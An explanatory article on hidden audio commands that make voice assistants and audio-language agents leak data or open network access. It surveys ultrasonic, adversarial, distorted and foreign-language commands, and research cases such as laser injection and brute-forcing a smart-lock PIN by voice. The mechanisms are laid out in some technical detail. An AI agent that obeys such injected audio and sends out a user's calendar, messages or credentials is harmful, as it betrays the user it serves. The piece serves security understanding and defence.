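# Hidden audio commands that make speech AI systems leak data or open network access

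## What is a hidden audio command, and which systems can act on one?

A hidden audio command is an instruction in sound that a machine follows but that people nearby do not hear, understand or notice. Suppose a user gives an AI assistant a recording of a meeting and asks for a summary. Someone else has altered the recording to include an instruction the user cannot hear, telling the assistant to fetch the user's calendar entries and email them to an outside address. An assistant that can read calendars and send email may follow the instruction.

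The example is close to a real experiment. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) disguised their changes to recordings as ordinary room echo and got three audio-language models to take those two steps in sequence. An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound directly as input, without first transcribing it. Earlier researchers aimed hidden commands at the simpler voice assistants in phones and smart speakers. The newer targets are voice agents, which listen, decide and act for a user through tools that can be anything from a light switch to an email account.

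### From sound to action

When someone asks a device to unlock a front door, the microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, which the device stores as a stream of numbers. Signal-processing software cleans the stream, for instance by suppressing background noise. Before the request goes further, a small detector that runs all the time checks for the wake word, a phrase such as "Hey Siri" that opens a session. Some systems also check whether the speaker was addressing the device. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in voice agents, describes one model that does both checks and the transcription.

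Once sound passes the gate, software converts it into either a written transcript or the output of an audio encoder, a component that represents the sound itself as numbers. The language model uses this input to work out what the request is and whether to answer or act. To act, it issues a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function, in this case the one that controls the lock. The surrounding software runs the function, which moves the bolt.

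A hidden command can enter this path early or late. A command sent over the air, meaning that a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone picks it up, has to survive every stage. It must also include the wake word, unless the owner has already opened a session. A command hidden in an audio file skips the microphone, the noise suppression and the wake word, because the user gives the file directly to the system.

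A system crosses what Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, call the commitment boundary when it writes its interpretation of what someone said into lasting memory, builds a plan on it or turns it into a request ready to run. Before that point, a wrong guess does no harm. Fast systems can start preparing an action while the speaker is still talking, so the boundary may come sooner than the user expects. An order stored in an agent's memory can also affect later conversations.

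### Cascaded systems and audio-language models

The designs differ most in how they process speech between input and response. A cascaded system transcribes speech to text and passes the text to a language model. This adds delay and loses tone, emphasis and overlapping voices, but it produces a transcript that software can filter before the system responds and a person can read afterwards. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* suggests this design for anyone who wants to store the transcript and run policy checks before the agent responds.

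The transcript offers only limited protection against hidden commands. If the speech recogniser transcribes one, it appears in the same plain text as the user's own words, and unless the system labels speakers, nothing shows that it came from a television. A careful human reader might notice it, but a filter that searches for forbidden content probably will not, because users do make requests such as "send my calendar to this address".

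An audio-language model processes speech without first transcribing it. It keeps cues that a transcript discards, which could in principle help it tell the owner's voice from a loudspeaker's. The drawback, according to Xu and colleagues, is that its internal decision-making is less visible, particularly when the same model also plans and calls tools. A developer could run a separate transcriber alongside the model, but that helps only against commands in recognisable words. Adversarial audio, a recording altered so slightly that it sounds ordinary to people but steers a model's output, need not contain any words that the transcriber would write down.

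The difference between audio-language models and cascades, which transcribe speech before a language model processes it, is smaller inside the models. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared the answers of audio-language models one by one with those of cascades built on the same language model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, Ultravox scored 0.93 with its matching cascade when sorting news stories by topic. Qwen2-Audio diverged more, scoring as low as 0.54 when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Billa also found that the literal transcript emerged in the models' internal states and that the models depended on it to do the tasks. So some audio-language models do transcribe speech, but users don't see the transcript by default. These were harmless classification tasks, though, so the agreement is weak evidence that adversarial audio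 would affect both designs in the same way.

Commercial products mix the two. In one design that OpenAI offers, a live model holds the conversation and a separate backend handles reasoning and tool use, while the developer's own application controls permissions. In any design, the tool call is readable and names a function and the values to pass to it. A check at that point can show what the system is about to do, but not whose voice asked for it.

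### Why sound is a hard case for prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them. It resembles older attacks in which someone types a command into a web form and a careless program runs it. Conventional software distinguishes code from data, and those attacks work when a program fails to keep the two apart. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) contrasts this with add-on instruction packages for AI agents, where nobody has defined such a separation. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the fetched web page as one sequence and has to infer which parts to obey.

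In audio prompt injection, a third party places instructions in sound and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A typed question and an attached document arrive separately, so a developer can label them. But when a user asks "what is this song?" while the song plays, the microphone picks up the request and the material to be analysed together. Chen and colleagues regard audio-language models as especially vulnerable because audio can serve as data and as instructions at the same time.

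Wang and colleagues divide the missing check into three parts. A system would have to establish what produced the sound, whether the speech was meant for this device, and whether that source has the authority to direct what happens next. Even perfect speech recognition would not answer these questions. Devices can also make this kind of mistake without an attacker. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+* reported that Siri on HomeView, an Apple home device, started talking to Siri on phones in the same house.

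### The attacker is someone other than the user

Hidden audio commands let a third party attack somebody else's assistant. Much of the research on attacking audio-language models is instead about jailbreaks, in which users attack their own assistant to get content that its maker forbids. A jailbreaker controls the entire input and has little reason to hide anything.

The third party has a harder task because it controls only some of the sound, cannot know what the user will say, and has to go unnoticed by a person who may be in the room. It has one large advantage, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and its command can be an ordinary one, such as emailing a calendar. Chen and colleagues note that a hijacked response can comply with a model's safety policies and still harm the user.

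In their scenario, the attacker never comes near the victim. The attacker alters a recording, a video or a piece of music, or speaks in an online meeting, and the user or the meeting software passes the sound to the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, instead study an attacker within acoustic range who plays sound while the owner talks to an agent on a phone. In their setup, the agent should trust only the owner's voice and no other sound in the room, but several of the agents they tested did not follow this rule.

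### Four ways of being hidden

- Inaudible: the sound lies outside the range of human hearing, but the microphone still registers it.
- Audible but unintelligible: people hear hiss, clicks or garbled noise from which the machine recovers words.
- Masked by other sound: speech, music or room echo covers the command. Most adversarial audio belongs here.
- Heard but not attended to: a listener who concentrated could make out the words, but they are in another language, or very fast, or part of a broadcast that nobody is following.

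Liu and colleagues sort their methods into three levels that fit this scheme fairly well: inaudible, audible but hard to understand, and audible but confusing. The last level includes unfamiliar dialects and foreign languages. All three use masking, because the injected sound plays underneath the owner's speech. They match inaudible commands to offices and libraries, where a strange noise would stand out, and noise-like commands to streets and cars.

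Whether a command is hidden depends on who is listening. A colleague who speaks Portuguese can understand a command in Portuguese, and anyone who replays a recording slowly can catch a command that went by too fast. An attacker who knows that the house is empty can exploit the same weakness with a plain spoken command.

### Two kinds of harm

The first harm is a data leak, which security specialists call exfiltration. Private data is moved to someone who is not entitled to it, which requires a way to read the data and a way to send it. In the calendar case, two ordinary tools did this, and neither is dangerous alone.

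The second is a network opening, meaning any change that gives an outsider a new way into a device, account or network. This includes joining an unfamiliar network, switching on a wireless link, giving up credentials and downloading software. Chen and colleagues' tests included downloading a file from a source the attacker controlled, and Liu and colleagues list malware installation among the attacker's goals. A stolen password is also private data, but it counts here as an opening because it matters mainly for what it unlocks.

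A leak is complete once the data has gone. An opening does its damage later, possibly when nobody remembers the sound that caused it.

Companies disagree about how much an assistant should be allowed to do. OpenAI leaves password changes to the user in Dots, its always-on personal agents, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta's Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026). But Apple has announced that Siri will find weak passwords and change them on the websites concerned, according to the Russian-language article *Apple превратит Siri в ИИ-агента* (2026), which summarizes an account by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman.

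### Products that listen and act in late 2026

Phones hold the most personal data. Apple (2026) presented Siri AI in June as an assistant that users start by saying "Hey Siri" or pressing a button, and that searches messages, emails and photos and takes actions across apps. Tom's Guide found that it could look up restaurants and draft a message about them in one go, but judged it well behind its rivals as an agent. According to Gurman, it should be able to control outside services such as OpenTable and Uber Eats from spring 2027. The Doubao AI Smartphone, on which Liu and colleagues tried some of their attacks, already has an agent that operates the phone.

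Smart speakers listen to whole rooms. Amazon's assistant Alexa+ can browse the web, complete tasks and book through Ticketmaster, Uber, Grubhub and OpenTable, though Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* reports complaints that it does these things inconsistently. The $99.99 Echo Dot that Amazon released in October contains a Wi-Fi extender and a hub for lights, locks and thermostats (Amazon, 2026). Amazon's announcement does not describe any way to reconfigure the Wi-Fi by voice.

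Meeting assistants take in sound from everyone on the call, including outsiders. Zoom's agent ZoomMate went on general sale in North America in June. It can update records, create tasks, draft messages and add calendar events across Salesforce, Slack, Jira and other business systems, based on what people said (さとまさ, 2026, *Zoom、AIチームメイト「ZoomMate」を一般提供 会議から業務実行まで自動化*, ASCII.jp). In October Zoom (2026) added a layer that links conversations with documents and activity in connected applications, which it said was meant to turn "conversations into completed work".

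Telephone agents are hard to classify because they are built to talk to strangers. OpenAI's Presence, launched in July, lets companies deploy agents that "use company systems" and "take approved actions" (OpenAI, 2026). These agents handle customer support and internal service requests by voice and chat, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails* (2026). A caller who talks such an agent into something improper is closer to a jailbreaker than to a hidden third party. A third party is involved when the sound comes from another source at the caller's end, such as a radio or another person in the room.

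Personal agents that run around the clock have the widest reach and the least supervision. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each Dot agent has its own cloud computer and browser, connects to more than 4,000 apps, takes spoken instructions and seeks approval before sensitive actions. Self-hosted agents, which people install and run themselves, have whatever limits their owners set. Chen and colleagues single out OpenClaw, which owners can connect to WhatsApp and Slack. Such an agent can fetch audio and video from web pages and incoming messages on its own, so a doctored clip can reach the model without anyone playing it.

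## How can a machine receive a command that people nearby miss?

People and machines miss different parts of the same sound, so a machine can receive a command that people nearby miss. Humans hear frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 hertz (vibrations per second), and the upper limit drops with age. Within that range, a loud sound can cover a quieter one, and a listener who hears every syllable may still not understand the sentence. Microphones and speech software also have limits, but different ones.

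Researchers have exploited three differences between what machines and people hear. A flaw in microphones turns sound that is too high for people to hear into ordinary speech inside the device. Speech software can react strongly to changes in a recording that listeners ignore. And some speech is clear enough for a machine to understand but not for the people in the room.

In all three cases only the command is hidden. People may still notice if the assistant answers aloud or lights up its screen, as *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) pointed out after testing inaudible commands on phones, smart speakers and a car.

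### Sound too high to hear

An ideal microphone produces an electrical signal in exact proportion to the air pressure that reaches it. Real microphones and amplifiers depart slightly from this, and engineers call the departure non-linearity. To a good approximation,

output = a·s + b·s²

where s is the incoming sound, a is the normal amplification and b is a much smaller number that measures the flaw. With everyday speech, the squared term adds a little distortion that nobody notices.

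Now suppose an attacker has a voice signal v and a steady tone c, whose frequency f is too high for people to hear. The attacker makes the strength of the tone rise and fall with the voice, much as an AM radio station does with its radio wave:

s = (1 + v)·c, where c = cos(2πft)

All the energy in s lies close to f, so people hear nothing. But squaring a tone gives a constant plus a tone at twice the frequency: c² = ½ + ½·cos(4πft). The squared term in the microphone's output therefore becomes

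b·s² = b/2 + b·v + (b/2)·v² + terms near 2f

The term b·v is the voice itself, back at ordinary speech frequencies. The constant b/2 makes no sound, and (b/2)·v² adds some distortion. The device filters out a·s and the terms near 2f, which are still too high to hear, before it digitizes the signal. It therefore records a slightly distorted version of a sentence that nobody in the room heard.

That filter is meant to remove sound above the range of hearing, but by the time the signal reaches it, the copy is already in the frequency range of speech. Moving the filter earlier would help only if the copy forms after it, and accounts differ on where that happens. According to *MetaGuardian* (2025), the amplifier mixes the frequencies, and a filter placed before it would reduce the problem, though changing commercial microphones or attaching external filters is difficult in practice. Zhang and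 colleagues measured the output of two common types of microphone before any amplifier and found that it already contained the copy. An electrical filter between the microphone and the amplifier would not remove that copy.

The effect is well established outside attack research. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer* (2019) describes commercial devices that use it to fill nearby microphones with noise that nobody hears, which protects people from being recorded.

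Early attacks used special ultrasonic loudspeakers. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary loudspeakers can send commands to speech-driven language models at frequencies close to the upper limit of human hearing.

Distance weakens a hidden command faster than it weakens a normal voice. In open air, doubling the distance halves the pressure of a sound. A microphone registers ordinary speech through the term a·s, so the speech signal also halves. The hidden copy depends on the square of the pressure, so it drops to a quarter. Air also absorbs very high sounds more than low ones, which shortens the range further.

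Position and angle matter because the waves are short. At 20,000 hertz a wave is less than 2 centimetres long, compared with about 34 centimetres at 1,000 hertz. Echoes from walls and furniture can therefore strengthen the signal at one spot and weaken it a centimetre away. Ling and colleagues describe the signal's path as highly sensitive to small changes in position and angle. A phone may stop receiving the command if somebody picks it up and turns it.

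The microphone's design matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues found that the greatest working distance ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres across the devices they tested. Phones from the same manufacturer running the same assistant differed widely, while two units of the same model behaved alike, which suggests that the audio hardware is the main cause. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted the commands almost completely. These were 2017 devices, and the team expected stronger equipment to reach further, so the distances are a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do today. The variation between devices is more useful because it means manufacturers can build microphones that are much less exposed.

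The attacker needs a suitable loudspeaker near the device but does not need access to its speech software. Knowing the device's model helps, because the attacker can buy the same one and study it. Bystanders usually notice nothing, although some of the team's signals spilled into the audible range and sounded like crickets. The team avoided the band just below 20,000 hertz because children can hear higher sounds than adults.

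This kind of command has to be played aloud, because only a microphone produces the squared term. It is doubtful that an ordinary online video could deliver it, since standard recordings hold frequencies only up to a little above the limit of hearing, and compression often discards the top of that range because listeners do not miss it. Zhang and colleagues suggested online videos as a way to reach victims but did not demonstrate it. Commands pitched just inside the limit of hearing are more likely to fit into a file, though that too depends on the compression.

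### Small changes to an ordinary recording

Adversarial audio targets the software, so it does not need a flaw in the microphone. It exploits the limits of human hearing. Every frequency has a hearing threshold, a loudness below which people hear nothing. Another sound raises the threshold at nearby frequencies, an effect known as masking. *Dompteur* (2021) describes how attackers use both limits to place changes where listeners will not perceive them. *Imperio* (2019) points out that MP3 compression uses the same limits to save space by discarding detail that people would not hear.

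The attacker looks for a change to a recording that makes a chosen output as likely as possible while the change itself stays small. In general form:

choose δ to maximise P(t | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original recording, δ is the change, and t is the output the attacker wants. P is the probability the model assigns to t when it receives the altered recording. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker will accept.

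For a speech recogniser, t is a false transcript, while for an audio-language model it can be a whole response, including one that triggers a tool call. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used nearly this formula, but without an original recording. They limited the loudness of a short burst of noise and tuned it until the model produced the output they had chosen.

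Someone who has the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, can solve this problem by calculation. A model is a long chain of arithmetic, so a computer can work backwards through it to find whether slightly raising each number in the recording would make t more or less likely. The attacker adjusts all the numbers a little to make t more likely, recalculates and repeats. A recording for a speech system typically has 16,000 numbers per second, so a 15-second clip has 240,000 numbers that the attacker can adjust.

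In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that a single large adjustment to a recording could garble its transcript, but producing a chosen phrase took repeated adjustments. With these, they made DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser whose parameters they had, output every phrase they tried. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. They compared this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room.

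An attacker can remove a person's words from a transcript with a smaller change to the audio than it takes to insert new ones. A change more than 45 decibels quieter than the recording was enough to make the recogniser transcribe nothing, whatever phrase was spoken. Making it transcribe classical music as speech took a change only about 20 decibels quieter than the music, or one tenth of its amplitude.

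Without the parameters, the attacker cannot calculate which way to adjust each number. The attacker can instead build the recording on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Chen and colleagues got partial transfer from models with published parameters to commercial agents of the same families, but judged transfer across families insufficient. A closed system is therefore more exposed if its maker has published the parameters of a closely related model. Sadasivan and colleagues similarly suggested that companies consider such attacks when deciding whether to release a model's parameters.

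The calculation is also harder for some audio-language models, which replace each short stretch of sound with the closest entry from a fixed list. Because a tiny change in the sound either switches the entry or has no effect, the backward calculation fails at that step. Chen and colleagues got around this with an approximation that blends the entries. It worked much less well on SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000 entries, than on models with more than 16,000. They attribute this to the small list, which leaves less room for fine adjustments.

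A third party cannot know what the user will ask, so Chen and colleagues tuned each recording against many sample requests at once. They also pushed the model to give the recording more weight relative to the request.

#### Why a room damages it

When a loudspeaker plays a recording, the microphone also picks up background noise and echoes that overlap with the direct sound. The loudspeaker and microphone each alter the balance of frequencies, and the device may start listening at any point in the clip. Recognisers can still understand ordinary speech because they were trained on speech recorded in such conditions. An adversarial change may fail because it is fitted to exact values, which playback alters.

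Carlini and Wagner's recordings stopped working when played aloud. Random noise too faint to disturb the recognition of normal speech also made them fail.

An attacker can make the change survive distortion by designing it to work on average across many distorted versions of the recording. *Imperio* does this with many simulated rooms. Sadasivan and colleagues applied random shifts in time, added noise and blanked out parts of the signal. Each added requirement rules out some changes, so the attacker usually needs a larger one. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, resisting noise required a change about 10 decibels louder, roughly three times the amplitude. Resisting MP3 compression required one about 15 decibels louder, more than five times the amplitude, which made it easier to hear.

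Newer methods hold up better after playback. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) used smartphones to re-record altered speech from a loudspeaker. The recogniser's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words against the correct transcript, was 78.23%. Unaltered speech re-recorded the same way scored 7.45%, so the room alone did not cause the high error rate. The test used one indoor arrangement, with the phone facing the loudspeaker. It also measured transcription errors, which are easier to cause than getting the recogniser to output a chosen command, because almost any wrong word counts.

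#### How well it hides

The best evidence that commands can be concealed comes from listening tests. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues kept their changes to the audio close to the thresholds of human hearing. For some files, participants could hardly tell the altered version from the original, even when they wore headphones and compared the two directly. But the team fed the files straight into the recogniser instead of playing them aloud in a room.

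A defender can remove a command hidden below the thresholds by filtering out what people cannot hear, which loses nothing that matters to them. Chen and colleagues rejected the approach for that reason. They instead imitated room echo, which changes parts of the sound that people do hear, but in a way that seems natural. They judged the sound's quality with computed measures, not listeners, and added a natural echo to the original for the comparison. Someone who knew the original might notice that it now sounds as if it came from a different room, but most victims will have nothing to compare it with.

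### Speech that people hear but do not follow

In the simplest case, people nearby hear the sound, which may even be loud, but do not recognise it as an instruction.

Distorted speech can carry a hidden command because traditional recognisers use only part of the signal. They cut the sound into frames of about a fiftieth of a second and keep a rough description of the strongest frequencies in each one. People also rely on cues that this description leaves out. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues reduced spoken commands to such a description and then turned it back into sound. The result kept what the recogniser needed but lost much of what makes speech easy to follow, and many listeners heard only noise.

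An attacker can make a hidden command without knowing the recogniser's parameters, by trying sounds on the system and seeing which ones it accepts. Researchers with full knowledge of a recogniser were able to make commands that people almost never understood.

Whether people understand a distorted command depends heavily on what they expect to hear. Anyone who already knows the words tends to hear them, so attackers are poor judges of their own commands and would have to test them on someone else. Familiar phrases are also hard to disguise. Nearly all of the team's listeners understood a distorted command to call the emergency services. But those listeners could replay the clips as often as they liked and had a financial reason to get the words right, whereas someone at home hears the sound once and isn't trying to decode it.

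It is unclear how well commands stripped down for older speech recognisers work on audio-language models. These models take in more of the sound, so a stripped-down command may lack something they need. But better handling of noisy speech could make them more likely to recover the words.

An attacker can hide a command without any signal processing by using a synthetic voice to speak it in a language that the machine understands and the people nearby don't. A speech model may handle dozens of languages, while the people in a room may know only one or two. They will hear the voice, but if it seems to come from a television or a video, they have little reason to care what it is saying.

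Very fast speech is a less reliable way to hide a command. Recognisers are trained mostly on speech at normal speeds and make more mistakes as it gets faster, so the attacker needs a speed at which people can't understand the words but the machine can still transcribe them. There is some room for this in principle, because DeepSpeech could output up to 50 characters per second, about three times the rate of ordinary conversation. Carlini and Wagner reached that limit, but with adversarial audio rather than sped-up speech.

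Commands in plain or foreign speech survive playback and compression best, because engineers design microphones, loudspeakers and compression formats to preserve speech. Distorted speech should also survive compression reasonably well, since compression is most likely to keep the strongest frequencies. Distance and noise are larger obstacles. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, phones no longer detected the commands from more than 3.5 metres away, or when the commands were less than 5 decibels louder than the background.

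### Sound too low to hear

Sound below 20 hertz is also inaudible, but some microphones pick it up. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether it affects audio-language models. They used one model to build a low-frequency signal, then added it unchanged to the inputs of six models, including two commercial ones. All six became less accurate, losing 11 to 15 percentage points on questions about speech, music and other sounds. The largest drop was 67 points, when one model, StepAudio2, had to identify a speaker's emotion.

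The low-frequency signal is interference, not a hidden command, because it made answers worse without getting any model to do something the researchers had chosen. Random audible noise with the same energy did about as much damage. On the emotion task, the noise cut StepAudio2's accuracy from 75% to 12%, and the low-frequency signal cut it to 8%. The advantage of the low-frequency signal is that people do not notice it.

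On a scale from 1 (imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable), 112 listeners gave the altered recordings an average of 1.33, against 1.17 for clean ones. But they listened through ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which generally reproduce very low frequencies poorly, so part of the signal may never have reached their ears. An attacker would face the same difficulty. The researchers note that a phone or laptop can't be relied on to produce the sound strongly enough, and they simulated what a microphone would pick up instead of playing the signal in a room.

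A command is also hard to fit into this range, because the signal occupied a band 15 hertz wide, while speech spreads over several thousand. The squared term in a microphone's response does not help, because it turns a 10 hertz tone into a constant and a 20 hertz tone, which is far below the frequencies of speech. For now, low-frequency sound could stop an assistant from understanding its owner, but no one has demonstrated it making an assistant obey a stranger.

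### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | What the attacker needs | What a bystander notices | Playback through a room | File compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound too high to hear | A suitable loudspeaker close to the device; knowing the device model helps | Usually nothing, occasionally a faint chirping | Necessary, because the microphone creates the command; distance, angle and hardware limit it | Probably destroys it when the format drops the highest frequencies |
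| Adversarial audio | Usually the parameters of the target model or a close relative | Nothing, faint noise or some extra echo | Destroys it unless the attacker prepares for it, which tends to make the change louder | Can survive MP3, with a louder change |
| Distorted speech | A way to try sounds on the target system | Strange noise, with words that some people make out | Works within a few metres if the background is not too loud | Probably survives |
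| Foreign or very fast speech | A synthetic voice | A voice that they cannot follow | Survives about as well as ordinary speech | Survives about as well as ordinary speech |

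## What have hidden commands done to real voice assistants?

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers used hidden commands to make phones and smart speakers place calls, read out text messages and change wireless settings. They tested the versions of Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google's assistants available at the time. Apple and Amazon have since released new versions, so the success rates below do not measure the risk to current devices.

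Those assistants worked from a list of actions that their makers had defined in advance. A hidden command had to match a request the assistant supported, and an attacker who wanted three actions usually had to send three commands. Some studies counted a command as successful if the recogniser transcribed it correctly, while others required the device to carry out the action. Correct transcription is much weaker evidence that a hidden command could, for example, open a door.

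### Commands at close range

In 2016 Carlini and colleagues played their distorted commands to a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google Now, Google's assistant at the time. The phones were about three metres from the loudspeakers in a conference room, with recorded background noise from places such as a shopping mall. They recognised the distorted wake phrase in 38 of 40 trials, compared with 36 for a normal voice. The distorted command to switch on airplane mode succeeded in only 18 trials, compared with 30 for a normal voice, and the command to call the emergency services in 16, compared with 36.

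Listeners still got the meaning of the distorted wake phrase in 22% of their transcriptions and of the distorted airplane command in 24%. For the best-hidden commands of 2016, where only one of 377 transcriptions conveyed the right meaning, the team used CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, rather than a phone. One of these commands, a request to take a picture, took 32 hours to generate, and Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away with almost no background noise.

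A year later Zhang and colleagues tried their inaudible commands on 16 types of device, including phones, an Apple Watch, laptops, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. They started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, which would let the person at the other end see and hear the room. They also switched a phone to airplane mode and interfered with the car's navigation. Airplane mode cuts connections instead of opening them, but the result shows that an inaudible command could change a phone's wireless settings.

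Their device-by-device results are weaker evidence than the demonstrations. The team counted a success when the recogniser's text matched the command word for word, and in the tests of control commands someone had already woken the assistant by hand. A request to the Echo to open the back door counted as a success because the Echo recognised the sentence, whether or not it could have opened a door.

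On Apple's devices, an attacker also had to wake Siri, which checked whether the wake phrase came in its owner's voice. The team trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it. Noise was a bigger problem. An Apple Watch recognised the airplane command every time in office-level noise, but in only 80% of trials in café-level noise and 30% in street-level noise.

### From a speech recogniser to a product

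The team at Ruhr University Bochum whose masked recordings listeners could hardly tell from the originals attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, rather than a commercial product. It first fed Kaldi audio files directly and later played recordings through loudspeakers. *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands*, from the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security, says that Alexa contains Kaldi, but the institute mentioned tests on commercial assistants only as a plan. An Echo has its own microphones and trained model, so a recording tuned to the researchers' copy of Kaldi might not work on it.

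Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, later tested songs with hidden commands on a real Echo. They made the songs using a method that another team had designed for commercial assistants. At the method's default strength, 3% of the recordings woke the speaker when played nearby. At a slightly higher strength, 83.5% did.

Audio that wakes a speaker may still fail to control it, though. The study focused on an Echo playing the attacker's audio through its own loudspeaker. In that setup, at most 2% of the recordings made it complete a command, and those that worked once worked again only about 15% of the time. The researchers judged adversarial audio too unreliable for a real attack and used plain synthetic speech for the rest of their tests.

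Tests on speakers connected to door locks suggest that adversarial recordings can do more damage than the Bochum institute thought. The institute had judged that they could not yet do much, because people used speech recognition mainly for convenience.

### Through a window and through a table

Distance protected most of these devices. Inaudible sound had reached about 7.6 metres at best, with many loudspeakers working together, and windows shortened the range further. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues got past this limit with lasers in *Light Commands* (2020). The microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a laser beam of changing brightness as if it were sound, so a beam whose brightness follows a voice recording makes the device register that recording. Although this is not a hidden sound, the device receives the same kind of false input, so the assistant's later behaviour is relevant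 to sound attacks too.

All 17 devices the team tested accepted commands this way. Two smart speakers responded at the end of a 110-metre corridor, the longest distance the team could safely use. The range for phones was shorter, at 5 to 10 metres. The team also controlled a Google Home from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window in another building.

The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, and the owner may notice the spot of light or the device's indicator lamps. An infrared beam made the spot invisible, but for safety reasons the team tested it only at 30 centimetres.

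The most serious finding was that once a Google Home accepted commands, an attacker could use it to unlock a front door by guessing the PIN. The speaker asked for a PIN before opening an August smart lock, but Google left PIN checks to the makers of connected devices, and August set no limit on wrong guesses. The team wrote a program that spoke one code after another in a synthetic voice until the door unlocked. Each guess took about 13 seconds, so trying every four-digit code would take 36 hours and every three-digit code 3.6 hours.

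Garage doors controlled by voice assistants often needed no PIN. Voice commands sent through a third-party add-on also unlocked a Tesla's doors and boot without a PIN, but the car would not start unless the key was nearby. Ford required a PIN but, like August, did not limit guesses. The researchers could unlock a Ford and start its engine, but the engine cut out as soon as they shifted out of park.

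In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) hid their equipment under the table on which a phone lay. Vibrations too high-pitched to hear travelled through the tabletop into the phone, and its microphone turned them into speech through the same flaw that Zhang and colleagues had exploited. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones, 11 running Google Assistant and four running Siri. It failed on a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both of which had curved backs. The team attributed the failures to the structure and materials of the phone body.

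The attack's range also depended on the table's material. The commands still worked at 30 feet (about 9 metres) along an aluminium strip, the longest the researchers could buy. The range was about half a metre on fibreboard, and the attack failed on a plastic table.

Of all these tests, this one came closest to a complete data leak, because the attacker could hear the assistant's answers. The attacker used a command to turn the phone's volume down, then asked for the latest text message, which might contain a one-time passcode. A microphone hidden under the table picked up the spoken reply and sent it out of the room, so the phone itself did not have to send anything. In a second demonstration, the researchers got a phone to call one of its owner's contacts and used an imitation of the owner's voice to ask for a door code.

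In a quiet laboratory, the phone's spoken replies at the three lowest volume settings were hard to distinguish from background noise beyond about 50 centimetres. Five volunteers who were not looking at their screens neither heard nor felt anything. Loud surroundings did little to block the commands, since most of their energy travelled through the table. At the noise level of a restaurant or airport, the phone still recognised the request to read messages in 80% of trials.

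In practice, the attack required somebody to plant the equipment and the owner to leave the phone on that table without looking at it. If the phone checked the speaker's voice, the attacker also needed a convincing imitation of the owner saying the wake phrase.

### When the loudspeaker belongs to the victim

Esposito and colleagues found that an Echo Dot acted on commands played through its own speaker, so an attacker did not need a separate loudspeaker. The attacker could pair a phone with the Echo Dot over Bluetooth and play the commands from there, or get the user to open a radio app that streamed the attacker's station. The radio method would work from anywhere and on many speakers at once, but the team tested the Bluetooth method because developers could publish radio apps only in the United States.

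An Echo normally lowers its volume when it detects the wake word, and this cut off longer commands. A second flaw let the team keep the volume up, and the following results depend on that flaw.

| Action | Successful attempts | Did Alexa ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Call a chosen phone number | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| Buy something on Amazon | 5 of 5, once with the wrong item | Yes |
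| Add, move or delete calendar events | 8 of 9 | Sometimes, but not when moving an event |

Asking for confirmation gave no protection, because the attacker could also play a spoken "yes". A call to the attacker's number lets the attacker listen through the speaker. The Echo shows a green light during a call, but only 27% of the 18 owners in the team's survey knew what the light meant.

The researchers could also make the speaker open a malicious skill (Amazon's term for a third-party Alexa app) that posed as Alexa. They tested it with volunteers in three households, and the skill captured all 41 requests they made. All the volunteers noticed slow or wrong answers, but only one thought it safer to restart the device.

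The closest these studies came to opening network access was a Bluetooth attack in the same households. A researcher who was briefly alone with the speaker turned its volume down, switched on Bluetooth by voice and paired a device with it. This took 25 seconds on average and required no PIN or hidden audio. The speaker stored the pairing, and the team later reconnected from outside all three homes and issued commands from there. In two cases they were 8 metres away with two walls in between.

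Everyone in the same room or behind a single wall noticed the commands, but nobody farther away in the house heard them. An attacker would have to wait until the owners were out or asleep.

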